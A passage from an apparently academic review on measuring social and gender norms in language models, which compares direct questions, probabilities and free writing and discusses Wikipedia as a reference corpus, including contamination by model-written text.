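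But fine-tuning can also introduce a preference that the base model did not show. When asked to "pick a word", the same base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the model's most common choice, at 14%, although the word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples. Later stages reduced its share to 2%.

Japan's rise could have either cause, since nobody has measured the probabilities behind it in this way. The OLMo 3 base model mentioned India slightly more often than Japan, which makes a hidden first preference for Japan less likely in that model. However, the model left nearly half the questions unanswered.

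### Following the norm or the person

Post-training can also change how much weight a model gives to a norm. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, had models choose between a local norm and someone's personal preference. In one case, guests at a meal in India are expected to wait for the host, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot. They took the norms from two collections, which cover 75 and 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write a plausible preference that conflicted with each norm. They then varied the country, age and sex of the people involved to produce 318,720 cases.

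Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, moved the models in different directions. Llama shifted most towards allowing the personal preference, and Qwen shifted slightly the same way. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm, with Mistral moving further. With a plain prompt, the final Llama model allowed the preference in 33% of cases and the final Mistral model in 0.02%.

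Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it trained Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which might have taught the model to treat a person's stated wish as a goal. Mistral mentions little beyond instruction tuning. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because the descriptions include little detail about the training data.

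The test is also artificial, because it is in English and allows no compromise, such as asking the host whether to start. The two options appeared in random order, so Mistral was not simply choosing the first one, but their wording may still partly explain a result as extreme as 0.02%.

Even with these limits, the experiment shows why a model's advice is unreliable evidence of what it learned from the web. Two assistants could have learned equally well that guests in India wait for the host and still give the hungry guest opposite advice.

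A model can also fail to use information that it represents internally when it answers. Laubrock (2026) found evidence of this in *Represented but misread*, which studied judgments of authorship and truth, not norms. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes separated German texts by people from texts by AI well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, the probes were almost perfect in every model, and post-training repaired the poor answers that several base models gave. Whether the same happens with norms is an open question, but a wrong answer about a norm does not prove that the model failed to learn it.

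### Attributing a norm to web text

Suppose an assistant's invented biographies mention husbands more often than wives. Before attributing this to the web, a researcher should have the base model continue the openings of similar biographies. If it also mentions husbands more often, pretraining text is the likely source. That text may include the output of other models, which is now common on the web.

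If only the assistant shows the gap, the researcher can compare the probabilities that the base model gives to "husband" and "wife" at the same points. A clear difference would suggest that post-training strengthened a tendency from pretraining. No difference would suggest that the gap came from the fine-tuning examples, which the researcher could search if they are public. If only the base model shows the gap, post-training has probably suppressed it, and the assistant's even-handed biographies are not evidence that people write that way.

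The size of a gap is less reliable than its direction because post-training can exaggerate a majority. Proportions in an assistant's output, such as the share of women in an encyclopedia it writes, are therefore poor estimates of the corresponding proportions in web text.

Outside researchers cannot run these checks on the leading commercial assistants, because the developers do not release the base models. Parikh notes that his findings about training stages apply to such models only by analogy. Researchers can establish that one of these assistants shows a norm, but they need separate evidence, such as counts from web text, to argue that the norm came from that text.

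## Eliciting norms from a model by question and by generation

In explicit elicitation, a researcher asks a model about a norm directly, for example whether an actress's biography should mention her husband. In implicit elicitation, the researcher has the model write the biography and checks whether a husband appears. Two other methods fall between these. The researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives to different wordings, or ask it to judge a story. These methods can give different results for the same model.

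### Comparing the probabilities of different wordings

The researcher writes a passage with a gap, fills the gap with each alternative, and computes the probability the model assigns to each version. The most probable version counts as the model's choice. This method works on base models, which may not answer questions, and it can detect a preference too weak to show up in a few generated texts.

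Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, used the method to test whether models respect people's pronouns. In one passage, Aamari uses the pronouns "xe/xem/xyrs" and is described as very stoic, and there is a gap before "rarely showed any emotion". The model passes if it assigns the passage a higher probability with "Xe" in the gap than with the other pronouns. For comparison, the researchers cut such passages off at the gap, let the model continue and checked the first pronoun it wrote.

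Across six models and three sets of tests, the two methods conflicted in 20.2% of cases. In the set that includes Aamari, the correlation between them was close to zero for most models and pronouns, so passing one test did little to predict passing the other. Filling a gap forces the model to choose a pronoun, whereas a model writing freely can repeat the name or turn to another character. People who read 2,400 of the generated texts found that some avoided pronouns and some added other gendered words, which a count of first pronouns misses.

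Wordings also differ in probability for reasons unrelated to the norm. A model may give "her husband" a higher probability than "her spouse" only because "spouse" is the rarer word. A longer wording usually has a lower total probability, since every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1.

### Asking directly

To question a model directly, researchers usually take a survey item, offer the model the same answers that people had and turn its choice into a number. But the answer a model writes is not always the one it gives the highest probability. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the two for ratings and found that Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95–99% of items, while an OLMo model did so for as few as 58%. One reason is that models write numbers token by token, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely number.

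The probabilities are also a poor estimate of how opinion divides in a population. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that they are much more concentrated on a few answers than people's opinions are, so it had models write out a percentage for each answer instead.

Wording can matter as much as the question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from value surveys to 12 models, on subjects such as trust, abortion and national pride. They placed 30 versions of an instruction before each question, some neutral, some friendly and some combative, and also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question they then calculated

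noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs they could measure. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of national values, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. However, the bottom of the fraction measures how far models differ from one another, so the ratio is also high when models agree. A ratio above 1 means that the question cannot reliably tell the models apart, which is a weaker finding than that their answers are random.

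*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that answers also changed greatly when the researchers reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. Some models refuse to answer certain questions. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic, declined the one on national pride. Dropping refused questions leaves only the less contested norms in the results.

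Borah and colleagues asked models what they would do themselves and, separately, what is socially appropriate. The models distinguished between the two more sharply than people did, so a model's answer to one question is a poor substitute for its answer to the other.

Direct prompts can also draw out whole sequences of expectations. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write if-then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, then fill in the steps between two actions and continue the chain. Some links describe how other people react (if someone gives a gift, they get thanked), so they are close to the expectations behind a norm. Two native speakers per country judged between 71% and 97% of the statements correct, depending on the country and language, but far fewer specific to the country. For Egypt, 57% of the English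 statements were culturally relevant, compared with only 13% of the Arabic ones. The English statements scored higher on most measures, although the Japanese and Indonesian chains were more coherent than the English chains for the same countries. The researchers warn that such material can reproduce stereotypes, according to *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university to which three of the four belong.

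### Judging a story

A story supplies details that a survey question leaves out. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), for instance, tests models on the morals they draw from stories. But readers from different backgrounds can draw different lessons from the same story, so there is no single correct answer to score against.

Liu and colleagues dealt with this by having people do the same task. They took film plots from English Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Three people with a background in the film's country read each plot and wrote three to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married. GPT-4o wrote five rules per plot, and five more when told to answer as someone from that culture.

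Other participants from the same countries then rated the rules. GPT-4o's rules averaged at least 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy in every country, matching the human-written rules for India and Iran and falling 0.2 points short for China. But participants found GPT-4o's rules more generic. A rule against deceiving one's family scores well for accuracy because almost anyone would accept it, but it doesn't show much knowledge of Iran. The difference in specificity was small, though, at about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and the human-written rules were not very specific either. Adding the cultural instruction made no significant difference.

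GPT-4o's rules were also less stereotypical than the human ones, but its answers became more stereotypical when the researchers instead had it rate ready-made rules as a person from each country. Chinese participants agreed moderately that "It is bad to work all of the time", while the model, answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed. It predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors are discouraged from living alone, but the Iranian participants were divided.

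Liu and colleagues conclude that training has hidden the model's stereotypes rather than removed them. Their examples fit that conclusion, but the researchers chose mostly rules that participants had already marked as stereotypical, so the examples do not show how common the problem is. Many of the participants also lived in English-speaking countries and may think differently from people in Tehran or Beijing. The researchers also report that GPT-4o is most closely aligned with American norms, but they compared its default ratings with its own ratings in the role of an American, an Indian and so on, rather than with ratings by Americans.

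### Writing freely

In free writing, the prompt does not mention the norm. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes 11,800 stories that gpt-4o-mini wrote from prompts that gave only a length and a nationality, such as Norwegian or Angolan. The researchers then had to decide what to look for in the stories.

*Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) measured bias in texts, including to-do lists, that models wrote about people with South Asian identities. Married people had the highest bias scores, often because of favourable associations, and single people commonly had the second highest because of unfavourable ones. Since both kinds of association raise the score, a reader has to check the texts to see which kind produced it.

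Genre is also a problem because a model that writes a film script may follow the conventions of film. A norm found in the script may therefore come from screenwriters rather than from the country where the film is set.

### Direct answers and generated media in four countries

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the World Bank, compared both models' answers to questions and their free writing with the same human survey. The researchers recruited 695 adults through Facebook advertisements: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. They asked respondents who most often performs each of 22 roles (12 occupations and 10 domestic activities) in their country, on a scale from "almost always men" (−2) to "almost always women" (+2).

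The survey therefore measured what people believe others do, which is close to Bicchieri's empirical expectations. For the 12 occupations, the American answers correlated at 0.95 with official labour statistics. The Indian answers correlated at only 0.42 across all 12, but at 0.89 for the five in the formal sector. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the gap to official statistics, which undercount women in informal work.

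The study tested eight models: GPT-5.1, four general-purpose open models, and three that other developers had adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. For the direct question, each model was asked to say in a sentence or two who typically performs the role, and told not to refuse or answer that it depends. For the free writing, each model wrote a text such as a script for a short video about a Kenyan working as a doctor, from a prompt that did not mention gender. GPT-4o mini converted the direct answers to the survey's scale and scored the main character of each text as −2 for a man, +2 for a woman and 0 if unclear.

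Direct answers followed the local survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. When the models wrote scripts and other media, the correlation fell by about 0.23 on average across all eight models. The scores moved 0.72 points towards men on a scale spanning four points (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). In percentages, the general-purpose models' direct answers were 44% male on average and their generated media 66%. Studies of film and television put the share of men at about 75%.

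Cooks changed most, from 16% male in direct answers to 79% in the generated media. Part of this may be a change of meaning, since "who cooks?" suggests a home kitchen and a script about a professional cook suggests a restaurant. But playing with children, which has no such double meaning, went from 17% to 63% male across all eight models. The male share rose for 15 of the 22 roles and fell for the other seven, including legislator and doctor, all of which were already mostly male in the direct answers.

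The two tasks also used different scales, because an answer could be "most often men" while a character could only be a man, a woman or unclear. When the researchers reduced the answers to three levels as well, the shift shrank to 0.54 and was only marginally significant.

### The effect of prompt language

The shift was much larger in some languages than in others:

| Language and nationality in the prompt | Male share, direct answers | Male share, generated media | Shift towards men (points) |
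|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Indian | 51% | 84% | 1.36 |
| Yoruba, Nigerian | 39% | 72% | 1.27 |
| Swahili, Kenyan | 47% | 62% | 0.64 |
| English, American | 41% | 51% | 0.44 |
| Hausa, Nigerian | 41% | 50% | 0.39 |
| English, Kenyan | 45% | 51% | 0.37 |
| English, Nigerian | 43% | 51% | 0.30 |
| English, Indian | 47% | 51% | 0.23 |

The last four shifts are not statistically significant. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a test in English alone would have missed most of the effect in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The overall figure of 66% seems to reflect the local languages, whose generated shares average 67%. In English, the generated share is 51.3% for all four nationalities. This match suggests that the researchers pooled the English scripts. If they did, the table cannot show whether naming a country in English made any difference.

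The design also makes the language effect hard to interpret. The writing prompts were entirely in the local language, but the direct questions were in English except for the name of the role. Some of the shift in the Hindi row may therefore come from the change of language rather than the change of task. Asking the direct question entirely in Hindi would separate the two effects.

Yoruba and Swahili have no separate words for "he" and "she", so GPT-4o mini had to infer a character's sex from names and other clues. Two people checked a sample of its decisions, and it matched them in 69 of the 71 cases where both saw a clear man or woman. But they read English translations, where the translator may have had to choose a pronoun. This problem cannot explain the Hindi result, because Hindi verbs often mark gender. Translation also caused at least one error, when the Yoruba prompt for "cook" confused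 cooks with police officers, so the researchers had to treat those data separately.

### Instructions that ask for balance

Kazemi and colleagues then added one of three instructions to the writing prompts: to make representation diverse and balanced, not to default to a male protagonist, or to match the country's real demographics.

The request for balance and the warning about male protagonists led every model except UlizaLlama3, the one adapted for Kenya, to produce more women than the survey would warrant. For GPT-5.1, the correlation between the generated media and the survey dropped from 0.45 to −0.22 with the request for balance and to −0.09 with the warning. The request for realism avoided this overshoot but brought no reliable improvement. The largest gain in correlation for any model under any instruction was 0.02. The researchers did not test an unrelated instruction, so they cannot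 tell how much of the change came from the content of the instructions and how much from adding any instruction at all.

The failure of the realism instruction is the most informative because the models could state who does what in Nigeria with fair accuracy, yet did not use that knowledge when told to write accordingly.

### Why answers and scripts may differ

These results may mean that a model can state one norm and follow another when it writes. Its answers resemble what people say about their own country, while its scripts resemble the films and television that people make. Post-training that exaggerates majorities could not produce this difference on its own. If the cook is usually a woman, such training might make the cook always a woman, but it would not make the cook a man.

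However, the resemblance to film holds for the average over all roles and much less for particular ones. In a study of films from several countries, about 84% of doctors and health managers were men, and on American prime-time television about 70% of doctors were. The models' doctors were 58% male by the researchers' conversion, a lower share than in their direct answers. Kazemi and colleagues did not trace the scripts to training text or test the base models, so it is a plausible guess that film is the source.

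UlizaLlama3 provides some evidence that training text matters. Its developers had trained it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only model whose generated media leaned more towards women than its answers did, by 0.26 points. N-ATLaS, the Nigerian model, started from a similar base model and moved 0.75 points towards men. But the two models wrote in different languages, and UlizaLlama3's shift is barely distinguishable from zero.

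Generated text does not always lean towards men. The English stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected from OLMo 3 had more women in most jobs than the statistics would warrant. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three tasks in English, French and Chinese, using 12 models and 18 occupations. The models picked a gendered word for the occupation from a list, wrote a story about someone in it, or wrote a news report about someone in it. Scores ranged from −1, if every choice went against the stereotype for the job, to 1, if every choice fitted it.

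In English, the word choices scored 0.5 to 0.8 and the stories 0.1 to 0.4. The news reports scored about 0 and featured mostly women. French stories leaned towards men, while French news reports and word choices leaned towards women. In Chinese, the tasks gave similar results. A model's answers therefore often differ from what it writes, but the size and direction of the difference have to be measured for each language and genre.

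### When an indirect test is close to a question

Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch spoken mainly by young people in cities. It includes words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English, such as *doekoe* for money. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people and models associate Straattaal with migrants. The study shows what an indirect test can and cannot reveal, although such an association is not itself a norm.

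The final analysis included 83 human participants, who took an Implicit Association Test in which they sorted words and names as fast as possible with two keys. They were quicker when Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Samira than with names such as Laura. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, a strong association. On a direct 100-point rating scale, they placed Straattaal 45 points closer to "with a migration background" than Standard Dutch. Participants' scores on the two measures were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.19, not statistically significant).

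Reaction times mean little for a language model, so the researchers gave seven models a list of words and two names, and had them assign a name to each word. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every choice fits the stereotype. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 0.80 and Qwen3-30B 0.05. Naming the two varieties and the two groups in the prompt raised scores by 0.36 on average. In the direct ratings, most models showed a gap close to the human gap of 45 points, but Qwen3-30B's gap was in the opposite direction.

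For models, the indirect and direct measures had a correlation of 0.58 even when the prompt did not name the categories. This figure is calculated across seven models under different instructions, while the human figure is calculated across individuals, so the two are not strictly equivalent.

Oldenhof and colleagues then gave the word-and-name task to 40 people. In 100 of the 160 tests, the participant assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every Standard Dutch word to the other name. Most participants had probably spotted the pattern and answered deliberately rather than by automatic association. Respondents can work out what a test measures even if it never asks them directly. "Implicit" therefore describes the elicitation task and is not evidence that the model has an unconscious attitude.

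This may also explain why the two measures agreed here and diverged in the World Bank study. In the word test, the model still chooses between two options in the prompt, much as it does when answering a survey question, whereas it has to invent a character when writing a script. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The study also had models answer as users or non-users of Straattaal. The models' overall ratings of the variety differed by 68 points between the two roles, compared with 21 points between real users and non-users. When answering as users, the models rated Straattaal above Standard Dutch. The human figure is rough because only 20 participants consistently called themselves users, but the gap between the model and human figures is large enough to suggest that role-play exaggerates how far groups disagree.

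### Names and wording that pass for culture

It is also hard to decide whether a freely written story reflects a culture at all. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) separates the surface of a story from its events and relationships, and points out that a model could adapt either to a country. For example, a model can change only the surface by setting a stock plot in Beijing, naming the grandmother Li and having the characters eat Sichuan food.

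Feng and colleagues measured how much such details contribute to the impression of culture. They extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as apple pie, the Latin Quarter and the Moon Festival, from the generated stories and news reports, but only 6.6% of the texts contained any. Another model rated each marker's relevance to the English-, French- and Chinese-speaking contexts, and the context that matched the text's language was rated highest every time. Taken alone, these ratings seem to be good evidence that the models adapt to culture.

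The researchers then trained a simple classifier to guess which language a marker came from. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original markers, as expected, since languages such as French and Chinese look different. Accuracy fell to 72.1% when the researchers translated everything into English, and to 55.8% when they also replaced names with a neutral word, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Wording and names therefore accounted for much of the difference between the languages, but some recognisable difference remained.

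Masking names can hide cultural knowledge, such as the knowledge of Paris a model uses when it sets a student's story in the Latin Quarter. The test also covered only the markers, which the researchers translated one by one, and not the plots around them. Norms are more likely to show in the plot, for example in who is expected to pay for dinner and how the others react if he doesn't.

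## Wikipedia and other human texts as reference corpora

A researcher needs comparable text by people to judge whether a model's story about who pays for dinner follows a human habit. Wikipedia is a common choice. Anyone may copy it, it exists in more than 300 languages, and its English edition had 2,135,812 biographies in June 2026, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of editors who write about women. Wikipedia also keeps earlier versions of its articles, so a researcher can see what an article said on a given date and who changed it. Its editors have also written down their rules more fully than most communities do.

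### How sources and editors shape the articles

Wikipedia records what volunteer editors chose to take from published sources. Its notability rules generally require independent published coverage before a subject can have an article, and its verifiability rules require a source for any claim another editor might challenge. These rules limit which customs Wikipedia describes, as well as which people. In *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, Bayer and Bri mention a study of German-language articles about Christmas markets. The articles on individual markets relied mainly on newspapers and on the websites of organisers and tourism bodies. Such an article will describe what regulars at the mulled-wine stall expect of one another only if a journalist or a tourist office wrote about it.

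Wikipedia's editors are not representative of any society. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) examined the most active editors of 80 English and 20 Arabic articles, using 800 pairings of an article with an editor. The editor publicly identified as female in 14.2% of the pairings. Many editors disclose nothing about themselves, so the rest are not all men, but *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025) gives a similar figure of roughly 10–15%. According to the available location data, the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan in 67.9% of the pairings. The sample of articles was small, and half of the English ones were on controversial subjects.

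Editors also remove much of the evidence of approval and blame, because Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks them to describe opinions without endorsing any. Bayer and Bri give an example from an experiment that tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model could apply this policy. In the example, a human editor had deleted the word "noted" from a mention of a photographer. A finished article is therefore better evidence of what editors usually mention than of what they approve of.

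An article's revision history and talk page, where editors discuss it, preserve some of what the article leaves out. Undoing another editor's change is a sanction that researchers can count. Baker and Al Sawadi found that editors undid changes more often in articles on controversial subjects than in articles on settled ones, and that discussions of the controversial articles contained more disputes over sources and more accusations of ideological bias. But these sanctions concern how to write an encyclopedia rather than life outside it.

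The rules that Wikipedia's editors write are another source. Heaberlin and DeDeo's *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* traces fifteen years of the linked pages that set out, describe and interpret the community's norms. The earliest users wrote norms that came to dominate the network and stayed dominant. These norms use abstract principles, such as neutrality, verifiability and assuming good faith, and cover both what editors write and how they treat each other. As the network grew, groups of related pages became less connected to each other, while the pages within each group became closer in meaning. Heaberlin and DeDeo compare this development to that of bureaucracies from before the information age.

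Wikipedia is an unusually good place to study how a community states its norms. The pages that state them are weaker evidence of how often editors follow them. Because early authors still influence these pages, a prominent rule may reflect their views more than those of today's editors.

### Women in Wikipedia's biographies

The most detailed study of how Wikipedia treats women, *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016), uses data from 2014. It found that 15.5% of English biographies were about women. Across the 20 largest editions, the share ranged from 13.2% in German to 22.6% in Korean.

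Women's low share of biographies does not show that editors are biased, since for most of history women had less access to the positions that make people notable. Wagner and colleagues therefore tested whether editors hold women to a higher standard. If they do, the women with biographies should be better known than the men. The researchers measured fame by the number of language editions with an article about each person. Among people born since 1900, there were 4.94 men for every woman, but among those with an article in only one edition there were 5.62. After adjustment for profession and decade of birth, women's biographies appeared in 1.13 times as many editions as men's. For people born before 1900, there was a slight effect in the opposite direction. The researchers could not tell whether the higher standard came from editors or already existed in newspapers and books.

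They also compared the wording of the opening sections. For each word or pair of words, they calculated

log [P(woman and phrase) ÷ (P(woman) × P(phrase))]

where P is the share of biographies. Suppose that 15% of biographies are about women and 2% contain "her husband". If the two were unrelated, 0.3% of biographies would have both. If 1.5% have both, the ratio is 5 and the score is well above zero.

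For people born before 1900, "her husband" was among the three phrases most associated with women, and "served", "elected" and "politician" were the three most associated with men. Wagner and colleagues sorted the 200 phrases most associated with each sex by topic. Words about gender, family and relationships were more prominent for women born both before and since 1900, but the difference in topics was statistically significant only for people born before 1900. In the infobox, however, the "spouse" entry was more frequent for women born since 1900. A comparison with model text can therefore depend on which part of the article the researcher uses.

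Some differences in tone remained despite the neutral style. Editors were almost 9% more likely to use adjectives, rather than more concrete words, when describing positive aspects of men's lives than of women's, and 1.62% more likely to use them for negative aspects of women's lives than of men's. An adjective describes a person in general ("a bad actor"), whereas a verb describes one event ("he failed in this play"). The differences fit a theory that people generalise about the virtues of their own group and the faults of others, but they are very small.

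Since then, the share of biographies about women has grown. Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone* reports that it reached 20% in mid-December 2024, with 408,183 of 2,040,570 biographies. WikiProject Women in Red put it at 20.38% on 20 June 2026. The two counts came from different tools, so they allow only a rough comparison, but they imply that about 28% of the biographies added in between are about women. This suggests that the share of women is considerably higher among recent additions than among older biographies.

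In some fields the gap has reversed. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026), in *Women in blue?*, review a study in which female biology professors became more likely than male ones to have a biography, a change it dates to 2022. The study covered 146 leading American research universities, according to ThePrint's *Wikipedia's gender gap is reversing—at least in biology* (2026). Fortune (2021) had earlier reported research by Francesca Tripodi which found that editors were more likely to nominate women's biographies for deletion than men's. A researcher who compared a current model with the 2014 figures could mistake a change among editors for an error in the model.

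### Differences between language editions

Wikipedia's language editions are attractive for comparing cultures because editors mostly write them separately. In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, Chen (2026) measured how differently 20 editions describe the same concepts, with 30 concepts each from religion, politics, science and technology, and popular culture. Chen used a program to turn each article's opening section into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two articles is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is zero when the vectors point in the same direction.

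These raw distances are misleading, because the program matches some pairs of languages better than others. Even for 30 concepts that should mean much the same everywhere, such as chemical elements, numbers and colours, the average distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian and 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. Chen therefore calculated

calibrated distance = distance for the concept − average distance for the neutral concepts in the same two languages

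If the Hindi and Chinese articles on pilgrimage were 0.42 apart, for example, the calibrated distance would be about 0.03.

Religion averaged +0.034, politics +0.005, popular culture −0.009, and science and technology −0.024. Within politics, the editions described democracy and human rights similarly but differed over censorship and refugees. Two other programs also ranked religion first and science last, but religion scored significantly higher than the neutral concepts under only one of the three programs. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences.

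A large distance can come from a difference in subject matter rather than in norms. If the Thai article on temples described Buddhist buildings and the English one described Greek ruins, the distance would be large even if neither group of editors disapproved of anything. InfoGap, another project Chen describes, instead compared individual facts in about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people in English, French and Russian. It found that the Russian edition included a disproportionate share of facts with negative connotations. This is closer to evidence of a norm, but it does not separate the editors' attitudes from those in their sources.

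A Wikipedia edition also represents a language rather than a country, and sometimes only a few of that language's speakers. Bayer and Bri cite a study of the Croatian Wikipedia in which right-wing administrators manipulated entries and used the neutrality and verifiability rules to suppress dissent, so those articles reflected the administrators' views rather than Croatian opinion. Small editions may also contain too little original text. Only 71% of Chen's concepts had a usable article in Swahili, and that edition relied more on bots and translation than any other in his sample.

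### When the model has already read the reference

Wikipedia is a standard part of training data. It was one of the five datasets used to train GPT-3 (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*). A model's text may therefore resemble Wikipedia because the model copied from it.

If a model writes a biography of Loretta Young and puts her elopement under "Career", as her Wikipedia article does, it may have memorised the article. The match is therefore little evidence of how the model treats actresses in general. An invented actress has no article to memorise, so if the model mentions her husband about as often as Wikipedia editors mention the husbands of real actresses, it has learned a general habit, though it may have learned it from Wikipedia.

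How much this matters depends on the question. If a researcher is asking whether norms pass from web text into models, learning from Wikipedia is an example of that process. That same learning is a serious flaw when the model is used as evidence about the world. Suppose Wikipedia overstates how often actresses of the 1930s married, and a model that learned from it gives the same figure. The agreement is not evidence that the figure is right, because the model's figure is not independent of Wikipedia's.

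With an open model, researchers can find copied passages using a tool such as OLMoTrace and then discard them. However, the tool cannot show whether a general habit in the model's writing came from Wikipedia or from the many other biographies on the web.

### Model-written text in Wikipedia

Language models also influence Wikipedia, since people have used them to write articles. Huang and colleagues tried to measure this influence from changes in vocabulary. They collected articles in eight categories, including art, biology, philosophy and sports, as they stood on 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025. The categories ranged in size from 31,132 to 55,121 articles.

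The method relies on words that models favour, such as "crucial" and "additionally". To find out how strongly a model favours each word, the researchers had GPT-4o mini revise the 2022 versions of some of Wikipedia's best articles and compared word frequencies before and after. For a single word, the estimated influence of models is

(current frequency − earlier frequency) ÷ (earlier frequency × proportional change when the model revises text)

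Suppose "crucial" used to appear 100 times per million words, and revision by the model raises that by 50%, to 150. If it now appears 101 times, the increase is 1/50 of what revising all the text would produce, so the articles look as if the model had revised 2% of their text. Huang and colleagues combined many words, giving more weight to those that are common and that the model changes most. They chose sets of words whose estimates had been stable before 2023, then subtracted any trend that was already under way.

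The estimated influence was about 1% in certain categories by the start of 2025. Wikipedia's use of auxiliary verbs fell slightly, consistent with models using fewer of them than people do, but the trend in the passive voice did not match the models' preference. The researchers acknowledge that estimates vary with the words used and that the evidence is mainly correlational. People may also have picked up "crucial" from reading model text, without using a model to write.

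An average of 1% over all articles can hide a much higher share in new ones, because most of the text is old. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors on newly created pages and found markedly more AI-generated text than in pages from before the release of GPT-3.5. The estimate by Huang and colleagues also stops almost two years ago, and model-written text has since spread quickly on the wider web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited by August 2026. The share was 11.6% among the most central sites, but these include platforms such as WordPress.org and Wix as well as Wikimedia, Wikipedia's parent organisation, so the figure is not an estimate for Wikipedia.

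A reference corpus that is even partly model-written can make models look more human than they are. In an extreme case, Huang and colleagues took a translation test built on Wikipedia sentences, replaced all the human reference translations with GPT-4o mini's, and rescored several translation systems. In French, the score of a Facebook system rose from 87.04 to 96.75, overtaking that of a rival, which rose only from 88.39 to 89.40. Contamination of 1% would have a far smaller effect, but it could matter when comparing models that differ only slightly.

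### Wikipedia's rules on model-written text

English Wikipedia's editors have tightened their rules on AI-generated text in stages. Heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that they changed the speedy deletion guideline in August 2025 in response to the growing number of AI articles. That November they adopted a guideline against using models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025), and in March 2026 they extended it to existing articles. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports overwhelming support for this change in a discussion among more than 40 editors, soon after a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles.

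The rule has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other editions, if they know the other language well enough to check the result. The ban was still in force in October, although model-written text was still appearing, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar rule in May, as InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports, and several other editions have one, though the rules vary.

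The rule is itself an injunctive norm, and it existed before anyone wrote it down in this form. The editor Hannah Clover told Adair that others had frowned on model-written text "for a while". Like other injunctive norms, the rule is poor evidence of what people do. Model-written text that editors added between late 2022 and March 2026 stays until somebody notices it, and the rule's exceptions permit some model wording. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) quotes an instructor who traced some suspicious passages in students' work to model-written text already in the articles they were editing.

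### Cleaner references and what they cost

The simplest way to avoid contamination is to use Wikipedia as it stood before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports student editors, ran an AI detector on years of past student work, and it flagged nothing from before that date. This supports the cut-off, but the detector's maker was on the panel where the organisation described the test, and student work is only a small part of Wikipedia. An old snapshot also contains some machine-written text, because simpler bots had been creating articles for years, and it misses recent changes, such as the growing share of new biographies that are about women.

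An old snapshot makes circularity worse, since almost every current model could have trained on it. To avoid circularity, a researcher needs text the model has not seen, such as articles written after its training data ends. For a current model, those articles come from the period when contamination is most likely. They also cover a narrow range of subjects, since many are about recent events and newly famous people.

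One way to avoid this overlap is to compare an old Wikipedia snapshot with a model whose training text ends even earlier, such as talkie's base model. But few such models exist, and their training text differs from the modern web in many ways besides lacking Wikipedia. Another option is to have a current model write about invented people and compare the results with texts about real people of the same sex, occupation and period, although this prevents only direct copying.

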